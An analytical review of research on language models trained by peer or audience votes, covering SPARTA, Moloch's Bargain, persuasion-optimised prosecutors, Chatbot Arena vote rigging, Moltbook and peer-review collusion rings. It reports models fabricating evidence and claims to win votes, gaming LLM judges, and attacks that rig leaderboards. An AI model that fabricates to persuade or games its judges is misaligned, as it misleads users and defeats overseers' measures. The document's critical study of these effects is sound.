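Because the printed formula takes an absolute value, its third factor rewards a favourite for an expected win as much as it would reward the underdog for an upset. The winner in the example gains 1.04 either way, while a win over an equal opponent earns almost nothing. This doesn't match the description by Jiang and colleagues, who say the factor gives a larger reward for beating a stronger opponent, as in the Elo ratings used in chess, where a favourite earns little for an expected win.

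The system also gives less weight to the votes of judges with low reputations. In each iteration from the second onwards, it reduces the weight of one more low-ranked judge and never restores it, even if the judge's ranking later improves. The first judge it demotes loses its vote completely, the next keeps 10% of its weight, the one after that 20%, and so on. By the last iteration, only three of the ten judges still have full votes.

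### How past wins can entrench a shared taste

A model earns its reputation by winning duels, and that reputation gives it more influence as a judge. This makes sense if good solvers are also good judges, but it also gives more influence to models that write what the other judges happen to like. For example, judges may prefer longer answers. When Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to medical questions, the shorter answer consistently lost, even when both reached the same conclusion.

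Suppose models A and B write long answers and prefer long answers when judging, while C writes short answers and judges only by looking for errors. Each starts with 10 reputation points. For simplicity, each duel moves one point from the loser to the winner. On easy questions all three answer correctly, but C loses to A when B is judging and to B when A is judging. After C has lost twice to each of the others, A and B have 12 points each and C has 6, even though C has made no mistakes in answering or judging.

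Now two other models compete on a hard question. One gives a long answer with an error that only C notices, and the other gives a short, correct answer.

| Answer | A's score | B's score | C's score | Equal weights | Weighted by reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Short and right | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

With equal weights, the correct answer would have won. C can win this vote only with more than a quarter of the total weight, and its share has fallen from a third to a fifth. All the models, including C, then train to prefer the long, wrong answer. At first only two judges preferred longer answers, but after enough such duels C may prefer them too.

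Jiang and colleagues recognise this risk and warn that a biased model could gain a high reputation and spread its bias to the rest of the pool. Their results suggest that reputation is a poor guide to ability, because its correlation with accuracy or judged quality averaged only 0.21 across all tasks. The models' answers also became more alike. By one measure of meaning, the average distance between answers to the same prompt fell by 20% between the first iteration and the last. The models may have been settling on a shared taste, but their answers would also have become more alike if they had all been learning to answer correctly.

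However, reputation seems to have done more good than harm in these runs. When Jiang and colleagues stopped updating it, results got worse on all four tasks tested, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 81.3% to 76.5%. Models that started out weaker could also finish first, as happened on four of the 12 tasks. The test without updates does not show whether reputation helped by finding better judges or by improving the choice of opponents, because SPARTA uses it for both.

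### Judged gains and checked gains

SPARTA's gains were largest on open-ended tasks and smaller on tasks with known answers. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the open-ended responses from 0 to 10 by comparing them with a reference answer.

| Task | How it was scored | Best starting model | After SPARTA | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | LLM judge | 5.36 | 7.12 | 33% |
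| COM² (commonsense reasoning) | LLM judge | 5.27 | 6.35 | 20% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | Known answers | 59.9% | 66.2% | 11% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Known answers | 77.8% | 81.3% | 4% |
| MATH, hard problems | Known answers | 19.9% | 21.2% | 7% |

We would expect this if the models had partly learned to write what LLM judges score highly. They were trained on votes from language models, and Gemini may share some of those models' preferences, such as favoring detail. The gain on hard MATH problems is about 16 more correct answers out of 1,269, which could easily be due to chance.

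But the comparison doesn't prove that the models gamed their peers' votes. A rise of 1.76 points on a judge's scale can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, and the tasks differ in how much a model can improve without new knowledge. Following instructions more fully is probably easier to learn than solving harder maths problems. Gemini was not one of the voters in training, so the models could not have learned its particular weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues also tested self-rewarding, in which a model trains on the marks it gives itself, and which reached only 5.56 on Alpaca. If training on any language model's votes were enough to raise Gemini's scores, self-rewarding should have gained more. Settling the question would require having people judge the answers or comparing answers of the same length.

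The way Jiang and colleagues chose their final models could also hide overoptimisation. SPARTA trains ten models over eight iterations, which produces 80 versions. For each task, the researchers reported the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions. If quality had peaked in the fourth iteration and then fallen while peer scores kept rising, they would have reported a version from the fourth iteration. This is a fair way to find the best model, but it requires an independent measure of quality.

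### Letting the votes choose the questions

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPARTA's duels and reputation-weighted judging but changes how the system picks prompts. SPARTA gives every prompt the same chance, while here an algorithm called the leader raises the chance of prompts that have recently produced useful duels. A duel counts as most useful when the prompt is hard, so that the answers score just above a minimum of 3 out of 10, and when the gap between the two scores is close to a target. The target gap shrinks during training, so the models learn from clear differences first and finer ones later. The system also pairs models with very different reputations at first and similar reputations towards the end.

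Peer scores therefore affect which questions are chosen as well as the reward. This avoids spending effort on questions that every model answers equally well. But it could also strengthen a preference the models share, because two correct answers of different lengths can produce a gap in scores just as a right and a wrong answer can, and the leader cannot tell these cases apart.

Hahn and colleagues added a second training method. Each model answers a prompt four times, its peers score every answer, and reinforcement learning uses those scores directly as the reward. SPARTA uses the votes only to determine which of two answers the models should prefer.

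With reinforcement learning, the new system's average over 12 tests was higher than SPARTA's in all three groups of models that Hahn and colleagues tried, by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%. Accuracy on MATH rose from 82.0% to 87.7% in one group, from 85.3% to 88.4% in another and from 85.4% to 86.9% in the third. On open-ended instructions, scored by a reward model, the new system did slightly better than SPARTA in two groups and clearly worse in the other, where the score fell from 6.27 to 5.21. The gains over SPARTA were therefore not concentrated on judged tasks, even though peer scores were now used directly as the reward.

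Some of the other results need checking. A model trained only on maths problems reportedly solved 96% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test, while one trained on MBPP itself solved 63%. Hahn and colleagues think the maths skill carried over to programming, but a fault in the test seems at least as likely. Hahn and colleagues also say in their abstract that ablations support reputation-weighted judging, but the ablations they describe in detail concern the choice of opponents, the size of the group and the leader. The clearest evidence for reputation weighting is still the drop that Jiang and colleagues saw when they stopped updating reputations.

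The weighting assumes that every model is trying to answer and judge honestly. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controlled one model could manipulate duels to raise its reputation, then use its extra weight to corrupt the training of all the others. Giving low-ranked judges' votes less weight protects somewhat against a model that performs badly, but not against one that has learned to win duels.

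## Competing for the votes of a simulated audience

A judge in CoMAS or SPARTA can at least check a solution against the problem, but people who read an advertisement or a campaign statement usually don't have the facts to check it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win votes from simulated buyers, voters and social-media users. The trained models generally won more votes and made more misleading claims. Most of the increases were small, though, and the headline percentages make them look larger than they were.

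### From audience choices to training data

Batu El and James Zou, of Stanford University, used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to write persuasive or popular messages while staying faithful to the source.

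GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by role-playing 20 characters. Each character read two messages based on the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for each source text, then trains on the one most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand (best-of-N sampling with N = 2). The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages, so that it might learn why one won. Models trained with text feedback won slightly more votes on average.

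### The three results

El and Zou report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Characters chose between a trained model's message and an untrained one's, and the first figure in each pair is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored. For example, "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The second figure is the relative increase in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misleading.

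Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation rate by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. In the election pair, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The table lists each rise beside the votes that the same trained model won.

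| Flagged behaviour | Model and method | Choices won | Before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
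| Disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

The 188.6% rise amounts to about three more flagged posts per hundred, but it was consistent. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and it flagged 16 to 18 of the 1,024 posts before training and 48 to 50 afterwards.

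The sales result is much weaker. In each of two of the three runs, the detector flagged 26 of Llama's 1,024 pitches both before and after training. The whole 14% rise comes from the third run, where the count rose from 18 to 28.

The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two methods and five kinds of behaviour. Both exceptions were in Llama's social-media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though the posts became more popular. Rejection fine-tuning raised the misrepresentation rate in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the simulated audience chose these pitches over the untrained model's only 50.1% of the time.

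### Why an unsupported claim costs nothing

The characters compare the two messages without seeing the source, and they have to choose one, so they can't reject both as doubtful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a sports watch case doesn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it describes soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description. Characters who like silicone now have a reason to choose this pitch, and they can't discover that the model made up the silicone.

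Training reinforces such claims even when they give a pitch only a slight advantage. Suppose 2% of pitches contain an invented detail, and a pitch with one beats a pitch without one 55% of the time. About 2.2% of the winning pitches then contain an invented detail, so a model that learns to write like the winners will invent details about 10% more often.

The instruction to stay faithful did not prevent this, because the votes did not depend on whether the model followed it. Winning messages became training data even if they broke the instruction.

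Misleading claims can explain only a small part of the extra votes. Even if every flagged post beat every unflagged one, the rise in Qwen's flagged posts would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points it gained in its share of votes. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, the rise would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points gained. Most of the success must have come from changes that the detector did not flag, such as a more appealing style, although El and Zou describe the result as competitive success "achieved at the cost of alignment".

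The votes also cannot fully explain the rise in misleading claims. Even if messages with invented numbers always win, choosing the better of two messages can at most double their share. In Qwen's posts, that share rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9-fold with text feedback, more than if the model had simply reproduced the mix of winning messages. Training may have taught it a broader habit, such as giving specific details, or made it less careful with sources in general. El and Zou could have tested this by training a control model on randomly chosen messages, but they compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other. Such a control might also have shown some increase, since misrepresentation rose in Qwen's sales pitches even though they won almost no extra votes.

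### What the detector counted

GPT-4o read each message with its source and answered a question about it. A message counted as disinformation if GPT-4o judged that it introduced any number or quantitative claim that the source did not explicitly contain. This test counts a correct figure that the model writing the message happened to know, and misses a false statement without numbers. In El and Zou's example, a post about a bombing gives the death toll as 80, where the article gives it as at least 78. "Disinformation" is a strong word for this error.

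The question about populism was whether a candidate used charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate can use without misleading anyone. The sales question, worded with terms from American consumer-protection law, was whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct. Read literally, this doesn't cover a pitch that only makes a false claim.

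El and Zou checked the detector against human labels on 20 messages per question, half of them positive and half negative. The detector matched the human labels on 18 of the 20 messages for four questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That is good agreement, but ten negative examples per question are too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would produce about ten false alarms per 1,024, while training raised the average number of flagged Llama pitches by only about three.

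### Do simulated voters resemble people?

The 20 characters are an odd sample of the public. El and Zou give two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film comedy *Galaxy Quest*. They therefore repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city.

The trained models won at least as many votes from this audience on most tasks, but the flagged share rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every comparison that measured them. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the effect's strength depends on the audience and the behaviour measured.

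El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In an online survey, 38 participants chose between pitches by Llama before and after training, for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each participant made about 25 of them, so it overstates the certainty. The match is still encouraging evidence that simulated buyers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch sells better.

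The survey is much weaker evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have contained a flagged claim. Participants also saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims against the product description. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. Outside knowledge may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage in front of them and still approved more wrong answers from the model after its training.

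No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment so far. El and Zou's 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the original headline figures. Later work cites the result without these qualifications. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of AI agents that sell software tools, says it shows that models trained to win sales or votes become more deceptive.

### Does it take a competitor?

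El and Zou attribute the behaviour to market competition, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of competition from those of optimisation. During training, the model's two messages were compared only with each other, as pairs of answers are in ordinary RLHF, which few people would call market competition.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a setup with no rival. One model played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. It had three turns and a fixed list of evidence to persuade a model playing a juror. Its reward was the rise in the juror's belief in conviction, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

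After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B raised a stubborn juror's belief, which started at 0.1, by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutor fabricated evidence in nearly every case against a stubborn juror and in 73% of cases against a neutral one. The model that played the juror also audited the speeches, so it could recognise these fabrications when asked to look for them.

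Competition is therefore not necessary, but this experiment doesn't show whether a competitor would make things worse. A defence lawyer, for example, might have exposed the fabrications (see the section on training with an opposing critic).

Across 8,800 simulated cases, the tactics most strongly associated with persuading a juror included false information and misrepresentation, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. Similarly, *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimised only to win became more deceptive, and that honest agents could also win but needed more forceful rhetoric.

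Other researchers have studied competition without training models to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and about two-thirds of those contained false factual claims. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. This suggests bad behaviour can spread between agents, which could not happen with a lone persuader. But many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The researchers could check 131 of them against a summary of the agent's reasoning, and none showed a clear intention to deceive. They also did not measure how often agents made such claims without rivals, so the 12.6%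 can't be attributed to competition.

### Making false claims costly

If false claims spread because nothing penalizes them, a penalty should reduce them. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic the auditor found in the prosecutor's speeches. After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B used 57% fewer of these tactics than at the start and was 27% more persuasive. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. It requires an auditor that can compare the speeches with the evidence, which El and Zou's audience could not do.

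Two simpler remedies had little effect. A prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden tactics reduced misaligned tactics by 6% to 14% before reinforcement learning, but the benefit faded during training. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the prohibited tactics, but it used them anyway. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed how often it used misaligned tactics.

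In a real market, buyers can help penalize fabrication by leaving bad reviews or demanding refunds. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates this with a star rating that partly determines merchants' sales. The prompt doesn't tell merchants that fabrication lowers their rating, so they have to learn this from experience.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested two such protections, reputation scores and warranties, on simulated sellers whose prompts put them under different kinds of financial pressure. Together, the protections almost eliminated deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or heavy debts, but in a price war deception returned to about the level seen with reputation scores alone. This is more direct evidence that competition matters than anything in El and Zou's experiment, because the sellers facing fees or debts were also under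 pressure, but not from rivals.

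## Votes on open platforms: Chatbot Arena and Moltbook

In most of the cases so far, a researcher or developer chose the voters, but on public websites voters decide for themselves whether to take part. This creates ways to win votes that have nothing to do with the answer. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by its visitors' votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity for a model's developer. Researchers have shown in simulation how to rig this ranking, and developers have found ways to climb it without false votes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents vote on each other's posts, but most posts and nearly all comments get no votes.

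### From blind votes to ratings

In each "battle" on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a prompt and two randomly chosen, anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site fits ratings to all the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models.

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points predicts that a model will win 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points predicts only 51.4%. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a paper on a newer site of the same kind, calculates that after 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the margin of error on the gap between them is still about 22 points either way. Neighbouring models are often closer than that, so a fairly small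 number of votes can reverse their order.

### How many false votes it takes

Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent favouritism. Two studies from January 2025 found that an attacker could usually work out which model had written an answer. They then simulated what the attacker could do with that knowledge, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, without interfering with the live site.

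Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Their simulated attacker recognises a chosen model 95% of the time and votes only when that model appears, always for it or always against it. The table shows how many of these votes it took to move each of the top five models by one place.

| Starting place | Votes the model already had | To rise one place | To fall one place |
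|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14,514 | – | 557 |
| 2nd | 20,071 | 696 | 454 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 |
| 4th | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 322 | – |

Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true of six of these eight moves. The third-placed model was the hardest to push down, probably because it already had the most votes. Among the bottom five models, which had at most 5,000 votes each, a move of one place took between 126 and 259 votes.

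These counts leave out battles in which the chosen model doesn't appear. With 129 models and random pairing, each appears in about one battle in 65. The attacker therefore needed about 35,000 battles to push the top model down one place, and 196,000 to do the same to the third-ranked model.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who votes in every battle, including those without the favoured model, and picks the vote that most helps that model. The table shows how many places a model ranked 92nd gained. Here "votes" counts every battle the attacker enters, so the figures correspond to Huang and colleagues' battles.

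| New votes | Attacker acts only when the model appears | Attacker acts in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12–13 | 21–22 |

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. In this table the first five places took about 1,000 votes each, so hundreds are probably enough only in favourable cases. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

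These results assume that the attacker knows every model's name. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to guess the names, and the gains averaged about five places with access to past votes and three with only the public ratings. However, that test used a leaderboard with only 25 models and about 23,000 votes, which is easier to manipulate than the larger real one.

### Why votes on other models' battles help

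A vote between two models can help a third because the ratings depend on each other. Suppose models T and R have never been paired, but each has played 100 battles against a model X. T won 50 of its battles and R won 52, so R leads T by 14 points. An attacker who favours T then votes for X in five new battles between R and X. R now has 52 wins and 53 losses against X, so its rating falls to about 3 points below X's. T's rating still equals X's, so T now ranks above R.

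On the real leaderboard, each model has many opponents and thousands of votes, so a single vote does much less. But it also affects every model that has faced either of the two in the battle. Min and colleagues' attacker uses this to help the favoured model overtake the one directly above it. The favoured model rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new battles.

### Defences against false votes

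Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. An attacker can avoid the suspension by varying the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught some attackers, but it missed most of those who mixed in about 20% ordinary votes. Mixing in those votes cost the attackers less than 15% of their gain.
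- Discarding votes against strong favourites cut the gain from ten places to six or seven.

The last defence also discards honest votes. Suppose honest voters would prefer the weaker of two models in 25% of their battles. If the site ignores every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, it discards all of the weaker model's wins, and the stronger model appears to win every battle between them.

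Huang and colleagues accept that no defence can stop an attacker who hires enough people, so they measure defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. They estimate that cost at about $440 with no defences. Logins and limits on votes per account force the attacker to obtain many accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per battle, or $77,000 for the 35,000 battles needed to lower the top model's rank. The researchers also tried publishing slightly inaccurate ratings. This made it possible to detect attackers who followed the published order to look like normal voters, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

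Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was then adding logins. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who usually votes like an ordinary visitor would be hard to notice.

### The Llama 4 episode

A developer can also climb the ranking with honest votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open models, but the version of its Maverick model on Chatbot Arena differed from the public one. Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the version's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its rules.

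The customised Maverick's rank was misleading even if every visitor who voted for it sincerely preferred its answers, because people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. The rank also gave Meta credit for learning what visitors like, which may differ from what makes an answer useful or correct.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena had let a small group of developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. The researchers examined two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers were not neutral, since they had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they first contacted the site in November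 2024 because Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles.

Picking the highest-rated of several versions, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, raises the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, with 1,000 votes each. By Kovuru and Jannu's formula, the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 22 points too high on average.

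LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every developer may test several versions, and that the bias from choosing the best one disappears quickly as new votes arrive. The claim about bias is correct when the bias comes from luck. If the chosen version collects another 9,000 votes after release, the 22 points shrink to about 2.

But real differences between versions persist as new votes come in. Suppose the versions' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner of the private test will then score about 46 points above the average version, and about 35 of those points will remain however many new votes it gets. Arena's visitors do prefer this version, but it may please them more without being more accurate. One critic quoted by The Decoder complained that small models with little real-world knowledge ranked near the top, while Claude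 3.5, one of his favourites for everyday use, ranked much lower. This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if some developers had learned to please the voters.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that the favoured developers had far more access to the site's data. Arena says that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, and that the largest companies often have several of these. Both accounts could be true, because a policy that applies equally to every developer can still give large developers more battles, and therefore more information about what visitors vote for.

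### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated on 30 April, still lets every developer test several unreleased versions, as capacity allows. Arena tests each version until it has at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it, and gives the results only to the developer. It also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

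Other rules now limit the advantage. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release, which removes most of the luck. A developer who wants a rank before release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, and Arena removes the model if the released version is different. This addresses the Llama 4 problem. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score secret. But the policy doesn't require developers to disclose how many private versions they tried, so they can still select for whatever visitors like.

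Arena also corrects for some of its voters' habits. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates the size of each bias and removes it when calculating the ratings. It can do this because it has a record of which answer was on the left and which company made each model, but it has no such record of which answers were merely pleasing.

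In June 2026 Arena added an agent leaderboard that uses votes and behavioural signals, such as whether people download the files an agent makes. These signals can also reward the wrong behaviour. Until 30 September, the leaderboard's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model earned nothing for being right the first time and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes.

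### CoArena's rules for counting votes

Kovuru and Jannu, who work for CoArena's makers, published detailed rules in September 2026 for deciding which votes count. On CoArena, two agents do a user's task at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and judges compare the results without knowing which agent produced each one.

CoArena excludes a battle if the text shown to judges names a model, if an outage stopped one agent, if the user ended one side early, or if the agents had different step limits. It also removes votes from judges it has marked as untrusted and votes cast in less time than it takes to read both results. The user who set the task may vote, but that vote counts only if nobody else has judged the battle. CoArena publishes how many battles it excludes and how many depend only on the user's vote.

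Each remaining battle has a weight:

w = γ × the average trust weight of the judges who decided it.

The factor γ is 0.25 for certain introductory battles shown to new users and 1 for all others. A judge's trust weight ranges from 0.1 to 1 and falls if the judge tends to choose the result on the left or often votes too quickly. If two judges with weights of 1 and 0.4 choose the same agent, the battle has a weight of 0.7.

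Kovuru and Jannu chose these two habits because neither can reflect an honest opinion of the agents. Judges with unusual tastes therefore keep their full weight. But a judge who votes slowly and always picks the same company's agent also keeps full weight, because CoArena shuffles the sides and that agent appears equally often on each. CoArena can also test judges on battles with known outcomes and drop those who fail, but a partisan judge could pass by answering honestly whenever the favoured agent isn't involved.

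Because one person's votes tend to reflect the same preferences, CoArena also groups each judge's votes when it calculates margins of error. It publishes no margin if there are too few judges. In one example with five agents, 211 votes from only three judges would not be enough. This is likely to matter in practice, because Kovuru and Jannu say that a few people cast most of the votes on a young site, often on tasks they set themselves. Kovuru and Jannu don't report how well any of the rules work, since all their figures are calculations or simulations.

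### Votes between agents on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, but its members are AI agents. They typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on a person's computer. Every 30 minutes by default, each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, which may involve reading, commenting or posting. Agents can vote posts and comments up or down. Each agent has a public reputation score called karma but earns nothing else by taking part.

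Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected posts and comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,312,238 | 6,706,026 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Median upvotes | 0 | 0 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Moltbook's agents almost never downvoted, and 99.1% of posts had no downvotes. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, whereas they typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. A simple explanation is that the checklist prompted agents to comment but not to vote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. CoMAS's evaluators also learned to approve everything, but they earned rewards for agreeing, and Moltbook's agents had no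 such reward.

Votes are so scarce that a single upvote puts a post ahead of more than half the posts on the site and puts a comment in the top 3%. A developer who used these votes as a reward would learn almost nothing from most posts, because they all have a score of zero.

### Did the votes follow quality?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes don't indicate a post's quality. Upvotes barely correlated with a post's word count (0.063) or with whether it contained a link (0.018). They correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.317), probably because posts with early votes appear higher in the feed, where more agents see them.

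These numbers don't fully support the conclusion, because length and links are poor measures of quality. In earlier cases, voters' preference for long answers was a fault, so a weak correlation between votes and length isn't necessarily a bad sign. Showing whether agents voted for better posts would require correlating votes with some rating of accuracy or usefulness.

The agent with the most karma on Moltbook had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned about 31,000 at most. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the karma came from outside the voting system, though deleted posts, votes on comments or a counting error might also explain some of it. Whatever the cause, a high karma score on Moltbook is not good evidence that other agents valued an agent's posts.

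### Coordination and independence

It is hard to tell whether Moltbook's agents coordinated their votes. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes, which could result from coordination or from popular agents being more visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a smaller study by Riegler and Gautam that found coordinated networks of bots among 19,802 posts, but bots that post together don't necessarily vote together. They also found that only 3.3% of interactions between agents were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. This suggests agents rarely returned each other's attention but doesn't rule out coordinated voting. To find a group that trades votes, like the rings of reviewers in the next section, researchers would need to know who voted for whom.

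It is also unclear how many of the accounts acted on their own. Software can register an account with a single request, though a person then has to verify it. One account took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. On the half-hourly schedule, it would have had to take about 31 actions at every check for all 40 days. Among the 100 most active accounts still running at the end, 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to scripts that send actions in batches.

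One person can run such a script on many accounts, so the 120,000 accounts may represent far fewer independent voters. Even agents with different owners download the same checklist. When Moltbook changed the firm rules in its instructions, such as limits on posting, the agents' behaviour changed immediately. Whoever controls the checklist could therefore probably change how thousands of agents vote by adding one line to it.

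## Collusion and sabotage in peer review

Peer review can affect a scientist's career, so more is at stake than in a vote on Moltbook. At large computer science conferences, reviewers have often submitted papers of their own, which compete with the papers they score for a limited number of places. Some reviewers have formed rings to trade good reviews, and researchers have used language models to simulate how such rings affect a conference. A voting rule from 2009 removes a reviewer's incentive to give rivals low scores, but it can't stop two reviewers from helping each other.

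### High scores for allies, low scores for rivals

A reviewer can collude by giving an ally's paper a higher score than it deserves, or sabotage a rival's paper by giving it a lower one. Unlike a colluder, a saboteur can't choose which paper benefits, because lowering a rival's score only frees a place for another paper.

Suppose sabotage gets one accepted paper rejected, and any of 40 rejected papers is equally likely to replace it. A reviewer with one paper among the 40 gains a 2.5% chance of acceptance. A ring of five reviewers, each with one paper among the 40, gains a 12.5% chance that one of its papers is accepted, at the same risk of detection. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Reviews Gate Access* that, in general, a ring of k members makes each act of sabotage worth k times as much. This result applies only if members count the whole ring's acceptances as their own.

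### Rings at computer science conferences

Michael Littman, a computer scientist, described one collusion ring in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. Its members told each other the titles of their papers, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote what. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid for each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Bidding means telling the organisers which papers one would like to review, and organisers try to respect these bids. Members who got the papers wrote very positive reviews. Colluders occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

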